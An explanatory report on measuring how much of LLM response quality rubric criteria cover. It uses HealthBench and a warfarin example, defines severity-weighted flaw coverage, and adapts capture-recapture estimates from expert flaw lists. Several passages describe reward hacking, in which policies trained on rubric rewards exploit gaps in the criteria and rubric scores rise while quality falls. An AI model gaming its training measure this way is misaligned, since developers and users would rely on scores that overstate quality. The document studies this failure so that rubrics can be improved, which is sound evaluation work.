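# Measuring How Much of Response Quality a Rubric's Criteria Cover

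## How rubrics score responses, and why their criteria can be incomplete

A rubric is a list of written criteria for marking a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models now use them to grade what their models write, mainly where a question has no single correct answer. A short program can check the result of a calculation, but not the quality of a reply to a worried patient. A rubric breaks the question of whether that reply is good into smaller questions that a person or another model can answer with a yes or a no. The answers add up to a score, which developers use to rank models and, increasingly, to train them.

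A merit or fault affects a response's score only if a criterion covers it, and nobody can list everything that may go right or wrong in a page of free text. The score therefore misses some of the response's quality. How much it misses matters to anyone who relies on the score, yet few people have tried to measure it. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, an audit of medical benchmarks, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) remark that nearly all the measuring effort goes into models' scores and very little into whether the rubric itself is sound.

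### Criteria, points and the score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three kinds of rubric, from coarse to fine. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, an analytic rubric yields a mark on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of statements that are each true or false of the response. Atomic rubrics are the relevant kind here. An author writes a list of criteria for one prompt, or sometimes for a class of prompts, and assigns points to each criterion. A grader then reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met. The grader is usually a language model, because having people grade thousands of responses is slow and expensive. Papers also call the grader a judge or a verifier.

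Suppose a patient types, "I forgot to take my warfarin last night. What should I do now?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and too much of it causes dangerous bleeding. A physician might write the four criteria below. The first three are invented for this example, but the fourth is real. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes it, including its penalty, from the medical benchmark HealthBench.

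| Criterion | Points | Does response A meet it? | Does response B meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to leave out the missed dose and take the next one at the usual time | +8 | yes | no |
| Advises the user to report the missed dose to the clinic that monitors their warfarin | +5 | yes | yes |
| Names signs of bleeding that call for urgent care | +3 | no | yes |
| Recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose | −8 | no | yes |

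A negative criterion describes a mistake, so a response "meets" it by making the mistake. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points on criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The numerator adds up the points, including penalties. The denominator is the most points any response could earn, which is 16 for the warfarin rubric. Response A earns 8 + 5 = 13 points and scores 0.81. Response B earns 5 + 3, loses 8 for the double dose, and scores 0. A reply that only recommended the double dose would score −0.5. HealthBench uses this formula, which *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out in detail. HealthBench then averages the scores over all conversations, counting each conversation equally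 however many criteria it has, and clips the average to between 0 and 1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which gives credit for every penalty a response avoids and divides by the total of all points, positive and negative alike. Response A then gets (13 + 8)/24, or 0.88, and response B gets 8/24, or 0.33, the same score as a blank response. For any one prompt, this formula only shifts and rescales the scores from the first, so both formulas rank responses in the same order.

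### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the standard example of a benchmark with a separate rubric for every prompt. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the physicians contributed over 11 months. Language models wrote most of the conversations.

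Each HealthBench criterion is worth from −10 to 10 points. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, which is useful in a conversation about a sore throat but not in one about warfarin. For the roughly 3,500 HealthBench questions that Agnoli and colleagues put to Google's search engine, about 70 percent of the criteria describe something a good response should contain, and about 30 percent describe something it should avoid. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades the response on each criterion separately.

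### How the score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behavior more common. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to compute the reward. For each prompt, the model being trained, called the policy, writes 16 responses. A second model grades each response against the rubric for that prompt, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each reward with the group's average and makes the responses that beat it slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely.

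*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that a rubric whose only criterion is a correct final answer gives the same right-or-wrong reward that developers already use for mathematics. Rubrics with more criteria extend the method to medicine or law. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the best rubric-trained model beat a model trained on a grader's overall rating from 1 to 10, by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench and 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. The science result is more informative here because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. The practice has spread beyond research papers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose technical reports suggest rubric-like criteria in training or data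 preparation, though such reports often document the practice only in part.

One of the 16 responses to the warfarin question might be identical to response A except for an extra sentence: "If you have a headache, ibuprofen is safe to take." This is a serious mistake, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. No criterion in the table covers this mistake, so the response would score 0.81, the same as response A, and GRPO would give both the same push.

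### Grader error and gaps in the rubric

A score can be wrong about a response for two reasons. One is grader error, which is a wrong verdict on a criterion that does address the point. For example, a grader might accept "ask your doctor if you have any questions" as advice to report the missed dose to the clinic. The other is a gap in the rubric. For the response with the ibuprofen sentence, the grader can get all four verdicts right and the score will still be too high, because no criterion covers that mistake.

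Mahmoud and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations". To isolate grader error, they had three stronger models judge the same responses against the same criteria and looked for points that the training grader had awarded but all three rejected. They found 53,447 such cases across four training runs. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some. In about 35 percent, the grader credited something the response had left unstated, and in the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea in place of the one the criterion named.

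Better graders make fewer of these errors. On medical prompts, the small model GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 83 percent of verdicts, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent. Some disagreement will probably remain with any grader, because physicians also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether a response met a criterion in 22.5 percent of cases. When Agnoli and colleagues rechecked a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with each other.

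A more accurate grader does not fix a gap in the rubric's criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies two terms from measurement theory to rubrics. Reliability is how consistently repeated gradings give the same result, and content validity is how well the rubric's content supports the interpretation people put on that result. A rubric can be reliable without having content validity. The paper's taxonomy of rubric failures includes "missing criteria", defined as a requirement of the prompt that no criterion evaluates. For example, a prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric awards points only for tone, grammar and spelling. This definition is narrower than "gap" as used here. Nobody asked about ibuprofen in the warfarin conversation, so a rubric that omits it skips no requirement of the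 prompt, but it still lets a bad response pass.

Dixit and Hosseini applied an earlier version of the taxonomy to HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with 525 conversations between clinicians and models. By the majority verdict of five model judges, 89.1 percent of the conversations lacked at least one criterion that the prompt implied. There are two reasons to treat this figure with caution. The benchmark has only 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, so omissions are unsurprising. The judges also agreed poorly about which items had which defects, even though they agreed closely when grading responses. This suggests that close agreement among graders is not evidence that a rubric is complete.

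The two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart when a criterion is very broad. One of the general criteria in *Health-SCORE* requires that the response contain only factually correct information. If this criterion is added to the warfarin rubric, the rubric covers the ibuprofen sentence, and failing to catch it becomes the grader's error. But the criterion gives the grader little help, because the grader must already know about the drug interaction. Aich and colleagues call such a criterion "ungrounded" instead of missing, meaning that the rubric names a fact to check but supplies nothing to check it against. The number of gaps in a rubric therefore depends partly on how generously one reads its broadest criteria.

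The rest of this report covers gaps in the rubric, and discusses grader error only where it interferes with measuring them. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that clinically serious errors often leave rubric scores unchanged, which suggests that these gaps matter. In training, both rubric gaps and grader error can lead to reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as a policy improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts of the measure, without improving the outcome its designers intended. This definition also covers a policy that merely neglects what isn't measured. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) quantifies reward hacking as the distance between the training reward and a separate signal of quality that depends on neither the training rubric nor the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues report a case in which rubric scores rose while overall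 quality fell, as judged by graders without the rubric.

### Instructions to be complete

People who commission rubrics know that the criteria can be incomplete, so they instruct rubric writers to cover everything. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, required criteria "thorough enough to cover all aspects of a perfect response". *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) repeats this requirement almost word for word and adds "with no gaps". It also says that if a rubric is complete, any response that satisfies all the positive criteria and triggers none of the negative ones "must constitute a genuinely high-quality answer".

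These instructions to rubric writers don't measure completeness, and a rubric written under them may be nearly complete or missing many criteria. Later quality checks do not necessarily show which is the case. At the end of data collection for PRBench, an independent expert reviewed each rubric and marked every criterion as agree or disagree, and the experts agreed on 93.9 percent. That is good evidence that the listed criteria belong in the rubrics, but the experts could not mark criteria that were missing.

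Practical limits also make the instruction harder to follow. In a pilot for their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that short lists of criteria missed the core of a case, while long ones spread the evaluation across minor details. Most cases seemed to need between 28 and 32 criteria, so they settled on exactly 30 for each as a compromise between coverage and focus. That is nearly three times the HealthBench median, although the cases differ too much for a direct comparison.

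A harder problem is that negative criteria are difficult to write in advance. A rubric writer can derive the positive criteria from an ideal answer before any model has responded, but an ideal answer doesn't show all the ways a response can go wrong. In the procedure of Abdoli and colleagues, experts write the positive criteria in advance and add negative criteria only after reading each response, for the errors they find in it. That is feasible with 302 responses, but a single pass through the 20,000 medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues, at 16 responses each, would produce 320,000. The policy also changes as it learns, so its later mistakes need not resemble its earlier ones.

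One advantage of Abdoli and colleagues' definition of completeness is that a single counterexample can prove a rubric incomplete. If the response with the ibuprofen sentence also had a line on the signs of bleeding, it would meet every positive criterion in the warfarin rubric, trigger no penalty and score 1.0, yet it could put the patient in hospital. This counterexample doesn't show how many other mistakes the rubric would miss, or how often real models make them.

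## What it means for a rubric to cover quality

The usual definition of a rubric includes no measure of how complete the rubric is. Chen and colleagues list four defining properties: the criteria are explicit, organized, separable from one another and verifiable. Three trivial criteria can have all four properties and still cover almost nothing that makes a response good. Measuring completeness requires first deciding what the rubric should cover. For people who rely on the scores, the most useful choice is the flaws in the responses that the rubric will grade.

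### Flaw coverage

A flaw is anything in a response, or missing from it, that a competent expert would hold against it. To compute flaw coverage, take a sample of responses from a stated source, such as one model's answers to patients' questions. List the flaws in each response and give each flaw a weight for its severity. Flaw coverage is the share of the total severity that belongs to flaws that at least one criterion catches:

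$$\text{flaw coverage} = \frac{\sum_f v_f\, c_f}{\sum_f v_f}$$

The sums run over every flaw in every sampled response. The severity of flaw $f$ is $v_f$, and $c_f$ is 1 if any criterion in the rubric for that prompt catches the flaw and 0 otherwise. A criterion catches a flaw if the flaw alone, in an otherwise sound response, would turn the correct verdict on that criterion against the response. Considering each flaw alone ensures that if two flaws in a response would each turn the same verdict against it, both count as caught.

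The table below applies this to the warfarin rubric and three responses, using invented severities. Responses A and B are the same as before, and C is A with an added sentence saying that ibuprofen is safe.

| Response | Flaw | Severity | Criterion that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Doesn't name signs of bleeding that call for urgent care | 2 | Names signs of bleeding |
| B | Recommends a double dose | 10 | Recommends a double dose (penalty) |
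| C | Doesn't name signs of bleeding that call for urgent care | 2 | Names signs of bleeding |
| C | Calls ibuprofen safe | 8 | None |

The caught flaws have a total severity of 14 out of 22, so flaw coverage is 64 percent. Without the severity weights it would be three flaws out of four, or 75 percent.

### Three choices behind the number

Flaw coverage depends heavily on which responses are in the sample. The warfarin rubric has a flaw coverage of 100 percent if the sample contains only responses A and B, but 20 percent if it contains only responses like C. A coverage figure therefore means little without a description of the sample. A figure for one model's responses may not hold for another model, or for the same model after more training.

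Someone must also decide which flaws count and how much. If a panel of physicians thinks that a short reply need not list signs of bleeding, two flaws drop out of the table and coverage falls to 10/18, or 56 percent. Severity must come from outside the rubric. If the rubric's own points served as severities, any flaw it omits, such as the ibuprofen mistake in the warfarin example, would have zero weight, and coverage would always be 100 percent. The list of flaws should come from outside too, because experts who had just read the rubric might leave out flaws that don't fit it. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes how markers who must report through a fixed list similarly filter out whatever doesn't fit it.

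Under the definition above, a criterion catches a flaw only if its verdict goes against the response. A looser standard would accept any criterion on the same topic as the flaw, even one that rewards the flaw. Suppose the warfarin rubric also had the criterion "Discusses interactions with other medicines". Response C would meet it by discussing ibuprofen, and so would earn points for its most dangerous sentence.

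Even then, the actual grader may not be able to reach the correct verdict. Nominal coverage is what the definition gives when the grader makes no mistakes. Effective coverage counts a flaw only if the actual grader also marks the response down on a criterion that catches it. Grader error accounts for the difference between the two.

The difference between nominal and effective coverage probably varies with the kind of criterion. In *Autorubric*, a paper on a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade the same reports from AI research assistants. The models disagreed on 27.9 percent of verdicts on criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 percent on criteria that called for enumeration or depth. When two graders give opposite verdicts on a criterion that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. Criteria about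 analysis may therefore add less to effective coverage than to nominal coverage.

### Other quantities called coverage

Three other quantities are also called coverage or used in its place. Criterion recall is the share of the criteria in a reference rubric that the tested rubric also contains in substance. If another physician's warfarin rubric included a warning about ibuprofen, comparing the two rubrics would reveal the gap before any model had written a response, but it would miss any gap the rubrics shared. Missing criteria also lower recall even if no real response would fail them. Matching criteria is also awkward because, as Sadler points out, two clusters of criteria can cover the same ground without corresponding one to one.

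Agreement with overall expert judgment is the extent to which rubric scores rank responses in the same order as experts who judge each response as a whole. This measure can detect qualities that experts recognize but can't put into words, which a list of flaws or a second rubric can't. But poor agreement doesn't show what the rubric is missing, and it may result from bad weights or grader error rather than a gap. Good agreement can also hide a gap if the flaws the rubric misses are rare or occur mostly in responses that score badly anyway. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, which compares rubrics with expert preferences on legal tasks. Each method amounts to its own definition of quality, and there is no standard independent of method for deciding which is right.

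A coarser measure, often used in mathematical models of optimization, is the share of quality dimensions, such as accuracy, safety and clarity, that have at least one criterion. It would reveal that the warfarin rubric has nothing on clarity, but it would miss the ibuprofen gap because the rubric already has a criterion on safety. The result also depends on how finely one divides quality, and in Sadler's view criteria could in theory be subdivided indefinitely.

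Several papers use "coverage" differently, to mean a response's score. ResearcherBench, a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria, has a "coverage score". In the formula Rao and Callison-Burch give, this is the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets. They found that reports from OpenAI's research assistant scored 0.62 with one grader and 0.77 with another. Both graders used the same criteria, so the score cannot measure how complete the criteria are.

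Zheng and colleagues use a stricter version in their Chinese medical benchmark. A response scores zero if it meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. The tenth criterion met and each one after it add 1/21, so a response that meets 15 scores 6/21, or 29 percent. They set the threshold at 10 because physicians' answers to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.19 criteria. Those answers left about 20 criteria unmet on average, but an expert wouldn't necessarily count each unmet criterion as a flaw, and a response can also have flaws that no criterion covers.

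These scores measure how much of the rubric a response satisfies, whereas flaw coverage measures what share of the responses' flaws the rubric covers. The two can differ greatly. If the only criterion is that the response be in English, nearly every English response satisfies the whole rubric, but the rubric covers almost none of the responses' flaws.

### Discrimination, reliability and grader accuracy

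Discrimination is how well scores separate better responses from worse ones in a given set. It requires some coverage, but a rubric can separate a strong model from a weak one using a few common mistakes and miss every other mistake that both models make. While building their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had experts grade answers from three models and dropped the cases on which the rubric scores exceeded 50 percent. This kept the benchmark hard, which leaves more room for scores to differ, but it did not test whether the remaining rubrics caught the flaws in those answers.

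Reliability and grader accuracy are assessed with a given set of criteria, so they don't measure how much of quality those criteria cover. In a test on college chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch showed a grader five marked examples, and its agreement with human verdicts rose from 78.0 to 80.7 percent. There were 27 criteria before and after, so nominal coverage could not have changed, though effective coverage may have risen a little. Yang and colleagues warn that graders can also agree because they all respond to surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

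### Four hard cases

Suppose a rubric's only criterion is "The answer is correct and complete." Its nominal coverage of factual mistakes and omissions is 100 percent, but its effective coverage is whatever the grader can find without help, so the rubric contributes almost nothing. The criterion is also all-or-nothing, so a response with one slip gets the same zero as a response with five dangerous errors. If such a criterion is added to a longer list, it counts again what the other criteria have already counted, a problem Sadler notes for criteria labeled "overall assessment".

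A rubric at the other extreme has 30 specific criteria, and every sampled response meets all of them. If the responses have any flaws, the rubric's flaw coverage is zero, because none of those flaws made a response fail a criterion. The rubric still looks thorough and might have high criterion recall against another expert's list. Zero is the correct value for that sample, but the same rubric might catch plenty of flaws in a weaker model's responses.

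A rubric can also penalize a flaw and still give the flawed response the higher score. If the warfarin rubric gains five easy criteria worth 4 points each, for things like a polite opening and tidy formatting, the maximum rises from 16 to 36 points. Response B, which recommends the dangerous double dose, meets all five and scores 20/36, or 0.56. A terse version of response A that meets none of them scores 13/36, or 0.36. The flaw still counts as covered, because the penalty for the double dose applied as its author intended.

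This failure comes from adding up the points. Sadler calls addition "fully compensatory", meaning that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. He contrasts it with a conjunctive rule, under which work must reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a given grade. Flaw coverage does not detect this failure, so a coverage estimate needs a separate check of how much each caught flaw lowers the score.

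The hardest case is a rare, fatal error that no sampled response contains. It adds nothing to either sum in the formula, so the estimate is the same whether or not the rubric would catch it. If the error occurs in one response in 1,000, a sample of 200 responses has an 82 percent chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. If the error is also 1,000 times as severe as a minor flaw, it contributes as much total severity across the source as a minor flaw in every response. The definition counts that severity because it covers the whole source, but an estimate from a modest sample usually misses it. One remedy is to insert the error into a response and see whether the score falls.

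### Underrepresentation and Sadler's argument

Test designers worried about measures that leave out part of what they should measure long before language models existed. In test theory, a construct is the attribute that a tester wants to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two main threats to the meaning of a test score. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a history test penalizes slow readers. He holds that both threats operate in every assessment.

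Flaw coverage measures only underrepresentation. A criterion that gave points for length alone would make the warfarin rubric worse without lowering its flaw coverage. Messick also distinguishes relevance from representativeness, because each task in a test may be relevant while the tasks together fail to represent the whole domain. The expert review of PRBench's criteria tested their relevance.

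Sadler argues that in university marking, no practical list of criteria can be fully representative. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but a collection he assembled from such lists contained more than 50 and was still not exhaustive. Any usable list is therefore a sample that leaves out most of the criteria an expert might need. A marker often realizes only on reading a piece of work that an unlisted criterion, which Sadler calls "emergent", is decisive. The marker cannot use it openly, because publishing the list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count.

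In his view, a longer list of criteria would not solve the problem, because some qualities are hard to put into words and others depend on how features combine. Six criteria already form 15 pairs, any of which might matter more than the separate verdicts suggest. A piece of work can be polished and contain every essential element but still not work as a whole.

Sadler also proposes a test of whether a list has "sufficient coverage". Nobody should be able to find or construct a work that is plainly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, or one that is strong on every criterion but isn't actually good. The ibuprofen counterexample violates the second requirement, and flaw coverage measures how badly a rubric fails it. The first requirement concerns merits the rubric doesn't reward, such as noticing that the patient often forgets doses and suggesting a pill organizer. Flaw coverage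 counts such a merit only if experts would consider its absence a flaw in other replies, so it misses some of the excellence that Sadler has in mind.

Sadler's figures don't transfer directly to AI rubrics. Teachers apply the same broad criteria, such as coherence or originality, to many different essays, while a HealthBench rubric applies to one conversation, so it has less to cover. Sadler also excludes tasks for which a few measurable criteria fully define quality. The argument about emergent criteria still applies to AI rubrics, since a rubric's author cannot foresee everything a model will write.

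The best reply to Sadler is that every list of criteria is incomplete, but this does not settle whether rubrics are useful. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and called for empirical study of the limitations. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, a summary of that review for teachers, make the same criticism of Sadler's article. The criticism is fair, because Sadler developed his observations in conversations with colleagues and did not count how often the problems occur. Campbell and Bokhove add that no tool is perfect, and that rubrics can capture enough to be useful.

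Evidence that experts' overall judgments also have problems strengthens the reply. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) analyzed 3,436 exam essays from a British university department where markers gave each essay an overall mark and also rated it on seven criteria. A team of staff expected critical thinking to account for 50 percent of the mark in the second year and 60 percent in the third. In a statistical model of the actual marks, it accounted for 32 and 31 percent, while knowledge and use of the literature accounted for just over half. The markers' overall impressions apparently did not reflect what the department said it valued. But the model included only the seven criteria, so the study could not show whether markers also responded to other qualities. The study weakens the case for treating overall judgment as the truth, which Sadler himself makes cautiously, but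 it does not refute his claim about omissions.

Campbell and Bokhove also report that most objections weaken when teachers use rubrics for feedback instead of grades. That defense does not apply to scores that rank models or serve as training rewards, where it matters how much the rubric misses. A rubric that catches 95 percent of flaws, weighted by severity, and one that catches 30 percent are both incomplete in Sadler's sense, and telling them apart requires counting the flaws in actual responses.

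## Having independent experts list every flaw

The most direct way to estimate flaw coverage is to have experts who have not seen the rubric read a sample of responses and write down everything wrong with them. Other people then calculate the percentage of those flaws that the criteria catch. This percentage can be badly off, because experts may complain about things that aren't flaws, describe one flaw in two different ways, or all overlook the same one. Most of the procedure is meant to prevent these errors or estimate their size.

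### The procedure

The experts review a random sample of responses from whatever source the coverage figure should describe, such as one model's replies to patients. A collection of well-known failures would make coverage look too high, because those failures tend to be striking and the rubric's author has probably heard of them too. On a fixed budget, it is better to sample many prompts with one or two responses each than a few prompts with many responses, because all the responses to a prompt are scored with the same rubric. Hiding which system wrote each response keeps the experts' opinions of that system from affecting how hard they look for flaws.

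Two or more experts then read every response separately and list every flaw, including anything important that is missing. They don't see the rubric, because seeing it could narrow their lists and inflate coverage. They also shouldn't discuss the responses until everyone has finished. A confident expert might talk a colleague out of a valid objection, and the overlap between the lists is informative only if each expert worked alone. For each flaw, the expert quotes the passage or names the missing content and explains what is wrong, so that others can check the entry.

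The next task is to merge duplicates. If expert A writes "wrong about ibuprofen" and expert B writes "ignores the bleeding risk of painkillers", they have found the same flaw, and counting both entries would give it double weight. Two entries can be treated as one flaw if a single correction would fix both. Merging applies only within a response. If five responses call ibuprofen safe, they contain five flaws, because flaw coverage adds up the flaws in every response.

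Merging the lists is difficult, as Hornbæk and Frøkjær found in usability testing, where evaluators watch people use a website or program and note what causes them trouble. Fifty novice evaluators ran tests and then compared the problems they had found, alone and in teams. Ten experts independently compared the same problems. The three groups fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. At least two people should therefore merge the lists separately, and a coverage study should report how much the result depends on who merged them.

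Some complaints will be wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares how well people and language models mark errors in text, reports a check of 108 marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. Only 45.3 percent were correct. Experts should do better, but they will still make some mistakes. A sensible rubric has no criteria for false complaints, so leaving them in the list makes coverage look too low.

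To remove mistaken complaints, another expert checks every complaint against reference works, without knowing who made it or whether the rubric covers it. The checker keeps a complaint if it is right, even if he or she wouldn't have thought of it. A vote among the experts who wrote the lists would be a poor substitute, because it would tend to throw out valid flaws that only one of them noticed. If the checker can't decide about some complaints, the study can report coverage with and without them.

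Severity ratings keep trivial flaws, which are often the most numerous, from dominating the result. The raters shouldn't see the rubric's points, and one rater is not enough. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced usability professionals analyzed recorded test sessions, nine using one set and ten using another. Of the problems that several participants reported, 24 percent in one set and 30 percent in the other were rated critical by one participant and minor by another. Averaging the ratings of several people makes the result less likely to depend on one person's threshold.

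People who neither wrote the rubric nor listed the flaws then match each flaw to the criteria. A rubric's author knows what the criteria were supposed to mean and may read them generously, while an expert who found an unusual flaw may want it to count as one the rubric missed. The matchers apply the strict standard for catching a flaw, so a criterion on the same topic is not enough. They should also note which flaws only a very broad criterion catches, such as one requiring all information to be accurate. The actual grader then scores the responses, which shows how many of the caught flaws lead to a deduction.

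The uncaught share is one minus flaw coverage. Its margin of error should treat the flaws under each prompt as a group. Suppose 160 equally severe flaws come from 40 prompts, four to each, and the criteria catch 60 percent. If the flaws are independent, the margin is about 8 points either way. But if the four flaws under each prompt are the same mistake in four responses, the rubric catches all of them or none, so there are only 40 independent observations and the margin is about 15 points. The usual method is to draw whole prompts at random from the sample, with replacement, recompute coverage, and repeat thousands of times to see how much the result varies.

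### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two physicians, A and B, list the flaws in a sample of a model's replies to patients. For simplicity, every flaw is equally severe. After merging and checking, A has 120 flaws and B has 100. They share 60, so together they found 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 distinct flaws.

| Who listed the flaw | Flaws | Caught by a criterion | Share caught |
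|---|---|---|---|
| Both physicians | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Only one physician | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| Either or both | 160 | 96 | 60% |

The rubric's criteria cover 96 of the 160 listed flaws, so nominal coverage is 60 percent. The grader deducts points for only 80 of those 96, so effective coverage is 50 percent. A better grader could recover the 16 flaws lost to grader error, but not the 64 that the rubric misses.

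These percentages describe only the flaws that somebody listed. A missed 40 of the 100 flaws B listed, and B missed half of A's. Since each missed so many of the flaws the other found, there are probably some that neither found.

### Estimating the flaws that both experts missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals that they can't all catch. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a new batch. If half of the new batch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains this method, called capture-recapture. The method also works with lists of people. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) used three overlapping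 casualty lists to estimate how many people had died in the war in Gaza.

For flaws, each expert's list takes the place of a catch. A found 60 of the 100 flaws on B's list. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, then A finds about 60 percent of flaws in general, and A's 120 flaws are about 60 percent of the total. The total is therefore 120/0.6 = 200. In symbols, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the lengths of the two lists and $m$ for the number of shared flaws, the estimate is

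$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{120 \times 100}{60} = 200$$

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Since the physicians listed 160 distinct flaws, about 40 remain unseen.

Nobody can match an unseen flaw to a criterion, so the formula gives only lower and upper limits on the true coverage. Nominal coverage is 96/200, or 48 percent, if the criteria cover none of the 40 unseen flaws, and 136/200, or 68 percent, if they cover all 40.

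The catch rates in the table suggest a figure between these limits. The criteria catch 75 percent of the flaws that both physicians noticed but only 51 percent of those that one of them noticed. This makes sense if the rubric's author has had similar training, because a flaw that is easy for one physician to overlook is easy for another to leave out of a rubric. The 40 unseen flaws are probably more like those that only one physician noticed than those that both did. If the criteria catch 51 percent of them, or about 20, coverage is 116/200, or about 58 percent. Coverage may be even lower, because the catch rate drops when only one physician noticed a flaw and may drop again when neither did.

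Chance also affects the overlap. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chapman estimator, a version of the formula with less bias in small samples. The estimator adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which makes the total 199 in this example. Its variance formula gives a standard error of about 11, so chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 177 to 221. That range is too narrow if flaws cluster by prompt. Resampling whole prompts solves this problem too, as long as each repetition recomputes the total along with the coverage.

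### How the overlap can mislead

Dulce Rubio and colleagues list four assumptions behind the two-list formula. The population must stay the same between the two catches, every member must have the same chance of capture, the catches must be independent, and nobody may misidentify which members are on both lists. When two experts read the same responses, the population of flaws stays the same, but the other three assumptions can all fail.

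Identification mistakes happen when the lists are merged. If the people merging them fail to match 10 of the 60 shared flaws, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimated total rises from 200 to 240. Merging entries that describe different flaws lowers the estimate. False complaints raise it, because two experts rarely invent the same one. Adding 15 false complaints to each list would raise the estimate from 200 to 259.

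Unequal chances of capture are a more serious problem, since some flaws are much easier to notice than others. Suppose some of the 160 flaws in the example are missing advice, which physicians spot easily, and the rest are subtle factual errors, which they often miss. The split below is also invented, but it adds up to the same lists as before.

| Kind of flaw | On A's list | On B's list | On both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
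|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing advice | 60 | 60 | 45 | 80 | 5 |
| Subtle factual errors | 60 | 40 | 15 | 160 | 75 |
| Sum of the two estimates | 120 | 100 | 60 | 240 | 80 |
| One estimate for all flaws | 120 | 100 | 60 | 200 | 40 |

Estimating easy and subtle flaws separately doubles the estimated number of unseen flaws, from 40 to 80. The single estimate is too low because most of the overlap between the physicians' lists comes from easy flaws, so it overstates how thoroughly they find subtle ones. Separate estimates help only if the categories actually divide easy flaws from subtle ones and each category has enough shared flaws for a stable result.

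Categories don't help with flaws that neither expert could recognize. If the responses contained another 100 errors about a drug interaction that A and B had never heard of, their lists and the estimate of 200 would stay the same, although the true total would be at least 300. Researchers can test whether a rubric catches an error that no expert lists by planting it, as Farrow and colleagues did.

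Shared training also violates the independence assumption. Two physicians who learned from the same guidelines will look for the same mistakes, so their lists will overlap more than those of two independent readers. The overlap then suggests that few flaws remain unlisted, when both physicians may have missed the same ones. Using language models instead of experts might make this worse. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares model and expert appraisals of research on microbes and cancer. It finds that models tended to emphasize the same limitations of a study, while experts generally gave different, complementary ones.

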